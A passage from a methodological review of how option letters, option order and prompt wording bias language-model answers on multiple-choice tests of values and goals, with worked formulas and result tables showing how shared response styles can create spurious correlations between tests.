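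The study measured the bias by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A model unaffected by the letters or positions of the options should have a standard deviation close to zero. The study compared the ordinary layout with one that had the letters in random order, so that B could mark the first or last option, and one that had no letters. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are below. ARC is a set of school science questions.

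| Version | Spread on MMLU (points) | Accuracy on MMLU | Spread on ARC (points) | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Digits 1 to 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the letters barely changed the spread. If the model had favoured a position, shuffling would have distributed that advantage among the letters and reduced the spread. Without letters there can be no label bias, and the spread nearly vanished when they were removed. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

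This is good evidence about GPT-3.5 Turbo, but removing the letters also meant that the model had to write out the whole option, and either change could have reduced the spread. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues switched from comparing the probabilities of the letters to comparing the probabilities of the option texts, which is a different measurement. *Look at the Text* objects that this line of research examined only the first token, where a preference for one letter is most likely to show, and did not check the text that models write.

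The effect of removing the letters varied by model. The bias almost disappeared in LLaMA-13B but remained pronounced in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B. In Llama 2 13B and 70B it rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that in those two models label bias and position bias had been working against each other, so removing the letters exposed the position bias.

A recent experiment shows more clearly that letters can weaken a position bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten models to write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, and recorded where each model put the correct answer. With letters, Llama models tended to put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost no model used D as often as the other letters. When Tang and colleagues asked for four options without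 letters, followed by the text of the correct one, the correct answer moved towards the first position in many of the models. One plausible reason is that, without lettered slots to fill, a model writes the right answer first and then invents wrong ones.

Writing a question is a different task from answering one, so this result doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues. It matters for tests of goals because testers often have a model write the items. If that model tends to put the power-seeking option in one slot, as these models did with the correct option, every model that favours that slot will look power-seeking.

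Removing the letters therefore leaves any position bias in place and can make it stronger. Printing the letters out of order avoids this but seems to make the question harder to follow, since accuracy fell by three to four points in the shuffled version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the label B on Huang's moral dilemmas, so at least one recent assistant still has a label bias on questions without a right answer.

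### Whether the bias is fading

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They placed the correct option of every MMLU question at A, B, C and D in turn, which made 56,168 prompts per run, and reported the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions. The eight models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All ran with thinking modes off and answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step". Li and colleagues also tested direct answers after five solved examples, and step-by-step answers to questions translated into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

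| Model | Direct | Direct, after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, average of four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
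| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias and that reasoning reduces it further. Their figures support the claim about reasoning better than the claim about size. When models answer directly, only the smallest has a clearly larger gap than the rest. Among the other seven, the gap ranges from 1.6 to 12.1 percentage points and doesn't consistently shrink as models get larger. Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger one than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2.

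Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, from 12.1 to 2.7 points in Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose slightly. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to the step-by-step instruction, GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1, the largest of the eight in that condition, while most of the others fell below 2. They describe models with a thinking mode as almost immune to position bias, but that claim rests on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove.

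Larger gaps appeared outside English. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic but less than 4 in each of the other three languages. Each language had 1,425 questions, and the difference between the best and worst of four figures can never be negative, so some of the gaps of one to three points are probably noise. The gaps of 20 or 30 points are too large to be noise. DeepSeek-V4 was the only model that stayed below 4 points in all five languages.

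The letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, so the gaps that Li and colleagues describe as position bias could come from a preference for certain letters, certain positions or both.

Other evidence from 2026 looks less encouraging. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. Tang and colleagues found that much stronger models placed the correct answer very unevenly among the letters when the models wrote questions. One would have to move about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's answers to spread them evenly over the four letters, compared with an eighth for the much older and smaller Mistral 7B. Reasoning helped only a little. The thinking version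 of Qwen3-30B would need 21% of its answers moved, and the ordinary version 28%.

These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because they come from different conditions. Ok and colleagues read first-token probabilities from models that did not reason before answering, and most of their models are small by current standards. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the content gave no reason to prefer one slot over another, so habit alone could determine the choice. When Tang and colleagues instructed the models to balance the letters, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to an even spread on the reading-comprehension and image tasks, so these models can avoid the skew but don't do so without being told to.

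The bias measured on a benchmark should also shrink as models become more accurate, even if their underlying preference for a position or letter doesn't weaken. If a tester asks each four-option question four times, so that every option appears once in every place, a question whose answer changes with the order must produce at least one wrong answer. If 95% of a model's answers are right, only 5% are wrong, so its answer can change on at most 20% of the questions. In general, the share of such questions is at most K(1 − A), where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. A model that scores 100% therefore shows no position bias on that benchmark, but it could still have a strong preference for the letter B that appears on questions with no right answer.

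### Close calls and questions without a right answer

This may explain the difference between tests of knowledge and tests of values. On a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the model gives one option a much higher probability than the others, and a mild preference for a letter can't change its answer. On a value question, the options may be close in probability, so the same mild preference can decide the answer.

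A simple model makes the idea precise. Let d be how strongly a model prefers the gamble for its content, and let s be its pull towards one slot, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers). The probability of choosing the gamble is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + s))

when the gamble is in the favoured slot, and the same with d − s when it is in the other. Take s = 1. If the model has no preference about the content, so d = 0, it chooses the gamble 73% of the time in the favoured slot and 27% in the other. With a clear preference, d = 2, the figures are 95% and 73%. With a strong one, d = 4, they are 99% and 95%. The pull is the same in all three cases, but the effect on the answers shrinks from 46 points to 4. A tester who records only the more probable answer would see it change with the order only in the first case, because there the pull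 is stronger than the preference.

Ok and colleagues provide the best test of this idea, although they used questions with right answers. They rotated each question's options through every position and counted how often the chosen content changed, which they call the *flip rate*. Across their pairs of model and benchmark, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 (where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Within each pair, when they compared a question that flipped with one that did not, the one that flipped had the smaller gap in probability between the two leading options about 85% of the time. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so flipping depended on how close the decision was, not on whether the model knew the answer. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that when they corrected for a model's letter preference,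 the answers that changed were mostly ones in which the model had little confidence.

The flip rate also separates how often a model's answer depends on the order of the options from how strongly those order-dependent answers favor one letter. A count of letters combines the two. For example, a model that changes its answer with the order on 10% of questions, and always ends up at A on those, chooses A 32.5% of the time over all the rotations, since its answers to the other 90% are spread evenly over the four letters. A model that changes its answer on half the questions, with 40% of those answers at A and 20% at each other letter, also chooses A 32.5% of the time. A count of letters would show the same bias in both, but the content of the options decides 90% of the first model's answers and 50% of the second's. Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate correlates with uncertainty, while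 the unevenness of the changed answers correlates with the model's preference for particular letters. Because their rotations kept the letters in order, their data can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

The argument from this evidence to value questions has two gaps. First, Ok and colleagues did not manipulate how close the options were. They estimated closeness from the probabilities in one printed order, which already include any letter preference, so a strong preference against the better option can make a clear question look close. Second, all their data come from questions with right answers. They also say that they have not shown what causes the flips.

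The explanation also fits the contrast between Huang's moral dilemmas and the easier moral stories, on which Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no yes/no bias. Both sets of questions are about values, so being about values isn't enough to make a question prone to response styles. A model with a firm view about deceiving its user should answer the same way wherever the honest option is listed. The risk is greatest for questions that testers choose because reasonable people disagree about them, and tests of values often use such questions.

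Reasoning should help on such questions only if it leads the model to a definite preference. It often does so on a factual question, but on a dilemma it may produce a balanced list of considerations and leave the options as closely matched as before. On Huang's dilemmas, reasoning reduced some biases and left others in place. The small gaps that Li and colleagues measured with step-by-step reasoning are therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model has no position bias on a test of goals.

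The size of the effect also matters when testers compare models. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models with scenarios in which both courses of action are legitimate. They warn that if the counted option always appears in the same slot, each model's slot preference adds a constant to its score. The log-odds model implies instead that the addition is large on scenarios where a language model is undecided and small on the others. Two language models with the same pull towards B but different degrees of conviction would therefore have different errors, and subtracting one correction per model would not fix this.

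### Where the bias comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

The most obvious explanation for a model's preference for certain letters is how often each letter was the correct answer in its training data. If C were correct more often than A in the exam questions a model had seen, the model might learn to favour C. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that counts against this explanation: Llama models of different sizes learned from the same data, yet did not share a consistent letter preference. They suspect that a mixture of data, training order and model size is responsible, but their experiments did not test this. None of these researchers ran the direct test, which would be to train models on data that differ only in how often each letter is correct.

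Of the proposed causes of these biases, example answers in the prompt have the strongest experimental support. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four options of random words and a "correct" answer picked at random. A model that used only the content should score 25%. They put five solved examples of the same kind before each question, and in some runs they moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the question. All 13 open models averaged at least 40%, and some got more than 95% of the questions right. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, cited the example answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored above 50% without mentioning them.

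Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. Accuracy fell in every model, to near 25% in several, but others stayed around 50%. With no letters to copy, the models that stayed around 50% had probably picked up the position of the correct answer in the examples. Like the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, this one changed the labels and the way of answering at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

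Solved examples affected ordinary questions too. Five of them widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap on MMLU from 15.3 points to 56.9. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B avoided C with no examples and favoured it with five. Tests of values seldom include solved examples, but asking 50 questions in one conversation has a similar effect on the context, which by the tenth question contains nine of the model's own answers. If the model copies patterns in its own answers as readily as patterns in examples, a chance run of Bs could lead to more Bs. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids this.

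Another possible cause is the step from choosing an option to giving its letter. If a model links options to letters only weakly, a preference for a letter can affect its answer after it has reached a conclusion. Nowak and colleagues show a science question on which Gemma 3 12B reached a conclusion that matched its reasoning only when it wrote the option out in full. GPT-3.5 Turbo also lost accuracy when Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, which suggests that making the link is somewhat difficult for the model. But the bias stayed the same size after the shuffling, which one would not expect if a weak link were causing it. Neither study measured whether models that make this link poorly are also more biased.

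Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations as it wrote multiple-choice questions, using the activations at the end of the question text, before the model had written any options. The classifier predicted the letter of the correct answer better than chance in every model they examined. They then took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had put the correct answer at A, and added to its activations a vector that pointed from "answer at A" to "answer at B". The correct answer moved to B in up to 22% of cases, compared with 8 to 10% for random vectors of the same length. So the position of the correct answer depends partly on something already present in the model before it writes the options. The intervention was crude, though, and sometimes changed the question as well, for example from the world's largest desert to the largest continent. The experiment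 also doesn't explain how training produced the preference for certain positions.

Another possible source of position bias is the *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to produce the high-scoring ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, moved the correct answer through positions A to D and checked whether five reward models' judgments changed. All five showed position bias, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions. The oldest strongly favoured the last option, and each of the newer ones favoured at least one position over the others. They also found the bias when they listed the options in running text.

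An assistant trained against such a model would earn more reward for answers in the favoured position, and might learn the preference. Fein and colleagues did not test whether this happens. Reward training can't be the only source of the bias, because LLaMA-30B, which had no such training, already preferred A by a wide margin. Reward training might strengthen such a preference, weaken it or replace it with another. Measuring the same model's letter and position preferences before and after the training would show which.

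## Format drift: answers that move with layout and wording

A bias towards the last option raises the share of last options chosen on nearly every close question, so a tester who knows about it can predict the direction of the error. Other effects of layout and wording are harder to predict. Suppose a model is asked how far it trusts its neighbours and answers "somewhat", but answers "not very much" when one letter of the question is mistyped. A similar typo in another question moves its answer towards more trust, and a second model gives the same answers with or without the typos.

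*Format drift* is a change in a model's answer after a change in layout or wording that keeps the meaning the same. The term does not imply a particular cause. A position bias produces drift when the tester reorders the options, but drift can also occur without a consistent bias, and answers may then shift in different directions across questions and models.

### Which changes move answers

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, to nine models. Each question came in its original form and in eleven altered ones. Five of these changed the wording of the question, with three kinds of typo, synonyms for five words, or a full paraphrase. Another five reversed the options, removed "don't know", added or removed a middle option, or added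 an appeal saying the answer mattered to the research. The last combined a paraphrase with reversed options. Every model answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews.

One of their measures is the share of questions whose altered version produced exactly the same distribution of answers as the original over 25 runs. The table gives this share for some of the changes, with an average over all nine models.

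| Change | Average of nine models | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" removed | 54% | 73% | 81% | 11% |
| Plea added | 52% | 82% | 74% | 11% |
| Two letters swapped | 49% | 76% | 65% | 10% |
| Synonyms | 48% | 58% | 71% | 13% |
| Random wrong letter | 40% | 52% | 58% | 3% |
| Options reversed | 37% | 50% | 68% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 35% | 61% | 53% | 0% |
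| Paraphrase and reversed options | 27% | 44% | 45% | 0% |

Paraphrasing and reversing the options each changed answers more than most other edits did, and combining them changed answers the most. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer to 69% of questions after the reversal and 53% after the paraphrase, but to only 24% after both. If the two effects had been independent, about 37% of answers would have stayed the same. Nearly all the models also changed their answers more on ten-point scales than on four-point ones.

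Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are steadier. The pattern holds within the Llama family, where the average share over ten of the changes falls from 61% for the 70-billion-parameter model to 25%, 9% and 5% for the smaller ones. It is much weaker across families, as Mistral 7B averaged 63%, slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Llama.

The measure also counts ordinary randomness as drift. If a model chose between two options with equal probability on every run, two batches of 25 answers to the *same* prompt would contain the same number of each answer only about 11% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models gave more varied answers to an unchanged question, so the low figures for Llama 3.2 1B may have little to do with typos or paraphrases.

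Reversing the order of the options was the only change that shifted answers in the same direction in all nine models. Each model chose the option that had been first more often once it was last. The increase ranged from 5% in Llama 3.2 1B to more than 2,000% in Llama 3.1 8B, though for so large an increase to be possible, Llama 3.1 8B must have chosen that option at most 73 times out of 1,550 before the reversal. The last option also had the last number on the scale, so the effect could come from its position or its number.

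### From early warnings to the models of 2026

Two older studies made the problem widely known. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only separators, spacing, capitals and numbering. They found a median gap of 7.5 accuracy points between the best and worst of ten formats, with gaps above 70 points on several tasks. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, asked models for their opinions on the 62 propositions of a political test, phrasing the request in ten nearly identical ways. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14, but both models always landed in the test's "libertarian left" quadrant.

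Later work has found the same combination of unstable answers and fairly stable overall positions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of opinion questions, including the political test and the World Values Survey, on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each kind of change, they measured the share of versions that received a model's most common answer. Synonyms barely mattered, with shares of 0.94 on facts and 0.93 on opinions. Changes to spacing, capitals and field layout mattered more, especially for opinions, with shares of 0.87 on facts and 0.74 on opinions.

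They report by far the lowest consistency for reordered options, 0.49 on facts and 0.33 on opinions. The figure for facts is hard to believe. A model cannot give the correct answer more often than its most common answer, so these models would have averaged at most 49% correct over the shuffled versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo already scored 84% on one of the three factual sets in 2023. The tested models may have been very weak, or consistency may have been counted by option letter instead of content, which would make a model that always chose the same content look inconsistent. Without option order, the averages are 0.91 for facts and 0.86 for opinions, so opinions still drift more, but by less than the headline result suggests.

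Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten value questions under 30 instructions that differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they told the model to answer as a human being. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation within a model, over repeated runs and reworded instructions, was larger than the spread between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model, was among the steadier ones, and its own variation exceeded the spread between models on only one question. But when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, it departed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other instructions. Many of these changes were small, since the standard deviation of its answers was 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Some may also be noise, because the study had no usable measurement of how much this model varies between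 identical runs.

Their study also shows how hard it is to tell whether a rewording keeps the same meaning. To get around one model's refusal, Nguyen and Ahmad had earlier asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's "How important is God". For that question, the typical ratio of variation within a model to spread between models was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 with the original.

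Other studies found more stable answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. Shuffling the options changed little except in Llama 3.2 1B, and the main conclusions held under other wordings. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording prompts mostly changed how strongly a model endorsed a value, not whether it did. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the political test by citing evidence that models lean the same way on several tests.

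Both sets of findings can be true because changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) separates the variation in a model's average score over prompt templates from the variation in its score on a single example. If a paraphrase moves five answers up and five down by the same amount, the average stays the same. This is acceptable if a tester reports only that a model leans left, but not if they quote its answer to a particular question or rank it against a close rival.

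### Model, layout and the interaction between them

Whether format drift spoils a comparison between models depends on how the drift varies from model to model. Suppose three models take a test of risk-taking, scored from 0 to 100, in two layouts. One layout puts each option on its own line, and the other runs the options together in a sentence.

| Model | Separate lines | Running sentence | Average | Model effect | Interaction, separate lines | Interaction, running sentence |
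|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 57 | 63 | 60 | +10 | −8 | +8 |
| Q | 63 | 37 | 50 | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| R | 45 | 35 | 40 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 45 | 50 | | | |

Leaving noise aside, each score is a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + layout effect + interaction

The overall average is 50. The *model effect* is a model's average minus the overall average. The *layout effect* is a layout's average minus the overall average, here +5 for separate lines and −5 for the running sentence. The *interaction* is what remains after subtracting the overall average and both effects. For Q on separate lines, this is 63 − 50 − 0 − 5 = +8.

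Without the interaction, P, Q and R would score 65, 55 and 45 on separate lines and 55, 45 and 35 in the running sentence. The layout would change every score but leave the order and the gaps the same, because its effect adds the same amount to each model's score. With the interaction, Q beats P by 6 points on separate lines and loses to it by 26 in the running sentence. The interaction reorders two models only when it is larger than the difference between their model effects, which is why R stays last in both layouts.

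The layout effect still matters for claims about a single model. Q looks like a risk-taker when it scores 63 on separate lines, but its average is 50. Of the 13 extra points, 5 come from a shift common to all three models. The ratio used by Nguyen and Ahmad counts such common shifts as noise, so it fairly reflects how unstable a model's absolute position is but can exaggerate how unstable a ranking is.

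An interaction can also arise when the pull is equally strong in every model, because the same pull moves the score more for a model with no strong preference between the answers than for one that strongly favors one answer.

Real interactions are often large enough to change rankings. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had at least one pair of paraphrased prompts that ranked the models in broadly opposite orders. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On 70 questions about sycophancy, GPT-5.2 had the best score in multiple-choice form and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. Part of this reversal may come from the scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones.

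A stronger case in the same study used one scoring method throughout. Gringras ran 500 sycophancy questions through software that splits a task into smaller ones and usually drops the answer options in the process. Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points more sycophantic and Meta's Llama 4 became 18.8 points less so. The average effect over the models was only 0.4 points, so a tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that the change was harmless. Dropping the options changes the task itself, so this goes beyond format drift in the strict sense.

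### When a whole battery shares one layout

Testers often use the same template for every test in a battery, a set of several tests given to a model. If the model's interaction with that template carries over from test to test, the scores share the same error. In the example, Q would gain 13 points on every test printed on separate lines, 5 from the layout effect and 8 from the interaction, so ten such tests would give consistent scores that are all too high.

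Adding more tests or questions in the same template doesn't reduce the error caused by the layout. If the interaction between model and layout has a standard deviation of 8 points, and each of ten tests uses its own independently chosen layout, the error left in the average is 8/√10, or about 2.5 points. If all ten tests share one layout, it stays at 8. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about using a model's internal activations to measure whether it recognises a test. Most of the variation came from the interaction between model and prompt, so averaging over prompts, but not over more test items, could repair the comparison.

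The usual margins of error don't capture format drift. Didenko and colleagues calculate theirs by resampling their 225 scenarios with the prompt fixed, which shows how much a score would change with other scenarios in the same layout. They state that variation between prompts is outside the scope of their benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over prompts requires all the versions to measure the same thing.

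High agreement between questionnaires can therefore mislead. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models a long and a short questionnaire on values. The two rankings of each model's values correlated at 0.74 on average. A ranking based on the probabilities the model gave to various replies to everyday requests correlated at only about 0.3 with either questionnaire. The questionnaires' shared layout could explain part of the gap, but Song and colleagues point to how obvious it is what the items measure. When they rewrote the items to hide this, the answers became less consistent.

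*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found correlations between 0.954 and 0.991 when it compared models' value profiles across questionnaire languages. This is better evidence that answers are stable across wording than across layout, because a translation changes the wording but can leave the scale, the order of the options and the form of the answer the same.

### Response style or unreliability

Format drift should count as a response style when the same change in layout or wording moves a model's answers in the same direction across many questions, regardless of their content, and does so again on new questions. If the answers move in no consistent direction, the drift is unreliability. To tell the two apart, a tester needs to know the direction of each change, which a consistency score does not record.

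Suppose a new layout moves a model's answers to 40 five-point items by one point each. If 20 go up and 20 go down, the average movement is zero. Single answers are then unreliable, but the errors largely cancel in the total. If 30 go up and 10 go down, the average movement is +0.5 with a standard error of about 0.14, so the layout biases answers towards the upper end of the scale. In the measurement model, b has a different value in each layout. The tester should also repeat the original layout, because some answers would have changed even without a new one.

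The average movement is informative only if the items have balanced keying. If answers go up on forward-keyed items and down on reverse-keyed ones, the model has moved towards the trait, not towards a part of the scale. This shift is neither a response style nor scatter, and the new wording may have changed how the model interpreted its role. Nguyen and Ahmad found something similar with tone, as both friendly and combative instructions moved their models, on average, towards the same corner of a map of cultural values. Asking more questions would not remove such a shift, so a tester who finds one should report the score under each wording.

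## How a shared response style makes unrelated tests correlate

When models differ in response style and each keeps its style across two tests, their scores can correlate even if the tests measure unrelated traits. Researchers often take such a correlation as evidence that two tests measure related things, so it matters how large a correlation response style alone can produce.

The measurement model gives the average score on a test as

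S = θ + cb, where c = 1 − 2p

and p is the share of reverse-keyed items. The factor c is the fraction of the style b that stays in the score alongside the trait θ. It is 1 for an all-forward test, 0.4 if 30% of the items are reversed, 0 with balanced keying and −1 if every item is reversed.

### Deriving the correlation

Take two tests of unrelated traits. Their scores are S₁ = θ₁ + c₁b and S₂ = θ₂ + c₂b, with the same b in both. Suppose that θ₁, θ₂ and b vary independently from model to model, and that the two traits vary equally. The *covariance* of the scores, which measures how far they vary together, is the sum of the covariances of their parts. The two traits contribute nothing, because they are independent of each other and of b. What remains is the part that b shares with itself, c₁c₂ var(b), where var(b) is the variance of b across the models. Dividing by the two standard deviations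 turns the covariance into a correlation:

r = c₁c₂ var(b) / (sd(S₁) × sd(S₂))

The variance of S₁ is var(θ) + c₁² var(b), and likewise for S₂. Noise would add to both variances and move r towards zero, but it becomes negligible when the tests have many items.

Suppose style makes up 85% of the variance of trait plus style, roughly the middle of the range that Meyer and colleagues estimated for language models, with var(b) = 0.85 and var(θ) = 0.15. If every item in both tests is forward-keyed, each score has a variance of 1 and r is 0.85. If 30% of the items in each test are reversed, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.136, each variance is 0.15 + 0.136 = 0.286, and r is 0.48. The table adds other cases and the values for a style share of 10%, near the low end of the estimate for people.

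| Reversed items in test 1 | Reversed items in test 2 | r, style 85% | r, style 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| None | 30% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| None | All | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| Half | Any share | 0 | 0 |

The last column helps to explain why testers can't simply apply habits from human psychology to models. A questionnaire with 30% reversed items leaves almost no correlation between unrelated traits in people, but it leaves a correlation of 0.48 in models, where the remaining style still varies about as much as the trait does (0.136 against 0.15). Balancing just one of the two tests removes the correlation, because c₁c₂ is then zero.

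The correlation between two all-forward tests also depends little on how the traits are really related. If the traits have a true correlation of r₀, the observed correlation is 0.85 + 0.15r₀, which is 0.85 when the traits are unrelated and 0.93 when their true correlation is 0.5. Even if the traits were exact opposites, so that models that wanted more influence wanted correspondingly less money, the two scores would correlate at +0.70.

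Larger batteries make the pattern look more convincing. With ten all-forward tests of ten unrelated traits, every pair correlates at 0.85. In a principal component analysis, which identifies the few dimensions that account for most of the variation, one dimension would account for 86.5%. A researcher could easily mistake that dimension for a general drive for power.

The formula assumes that b is identical in both tests. If the values of b on the two tests are only partly correlated, the covariance shrinks in proportion, so a correlation of 0.5 between them would produce r = 0.43 instead of 0.85.

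### What has to vary

The variance of b produces the correlation, and its average has no effect on it. An example with four invented models illustrates this, using two tests with only forward-keyed items and a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Style b | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 1 if b is +0.5 in all | Score 2 if b is +0.5 in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2.8 | 2.8 | +0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
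| L | 2.8 | 3.2 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| M | 3.2 | 2.8 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| N | 3.2 | 3.2 | +0.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The traits are uncorrelated, but scores 1 and 2 correlate at 0.86 because the models differ in response style. When all four models have the same style, every score is half a point too high, but the correlation is zero. A study can therefore report badly inflated scores with sound correlations, or scores with little inflation and misleading correlations. Subtracting the average bias from every model's score corrects the scores in the first case, but it doesn't correct the correlations in the second because the differences between the models remain.

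The size of the effect therefore depends on what the tester compares. Models from different developers may differ widely in b, whereas repeated runs of one model on one prompt share the same b and can show no spurious correlation. Between these extremes are *checkpoints*, versions of one model saved at different points in training. If training gradually makes a model more inclined to agree, its scores on every all-forward test will rise together, and the tester may conclude that a goal taught in one area has spread to others. Scores can also rise and fall together when one model is tested with several prompts, because b can differ between layouts. A correlation between two tests across prompts then gives some evidence about layouts but little about goals.

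### Drift towards chance

Balanced keying removes the correlation only if the style adds a fixed amount to each answer. Models that answer by letter can also stop responding to the content on some items, and return the same letter after the contents behind the letters have changed places. Call these answers locked. On a two-option test with balanced keying, the locked letter stands for the trait-relevant option in half of the items, so a model whose answers were all locked would score 0.5. If L is the share of locked answers, t is the rate at which the model chooses the trait-relevant option on the other items, and g is the score that locked answers earn, the model's score is

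S = (1 − L)t + Lg

Suppose a model has a true rate of 0.1 on both a test of power-seeking and a test of wealth-seeking. With no locked answers it scores 0.1 on both. With 20% locked it scores 0.18, with 40% it scores 0.26 and with 60% it scores 0.34. If several such models differed only in their share of locked answers, the two tests would correlate perfectly, apart from noise, although no model seeks power or wealth more than another. The correlation would still be 0.79 if the locked share were spread evenly between 0 and 60% and the true rates varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05.

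Balanced keying can't prevent this drift, because it gives locked answers an average score of 0.5, which is far from the model's true rate. The drift disappears only when the true rate is 0.5. On a test of honesty where models choose the honest option 90% of the time, locked answers pull the score down, to 0.66 when L is 60%. Honesty scores would then correlate negatively with power-seeking scores, so power-seeking models would also look dishonest to a tester, as one would expect of badly aligned models.

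In the log-odds model, where s is the pull towards one slot, an ordinary letter preference can cause drift. A model with a true rate of 0.1 has d = −2.2. Averaged over both orders of the options, it chooses the trait-relevant option 14% of the time when s is 1, 23% when s is 2 and 35% when s is 3. The fixed-amount formula predicts no change, which is accurate only for weak pulls. The measured rate moves towards 0.5 whether the model favours A or B.

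Drift might also look like an effect of capability. Ok and colleagues found that answers depend less on option order where models are more accurate. If that holds for questions about goals, weaker models would score closer to chance on tests of undesirable goals, and stronger models would appear to have better values.

### What survey researchers found in people

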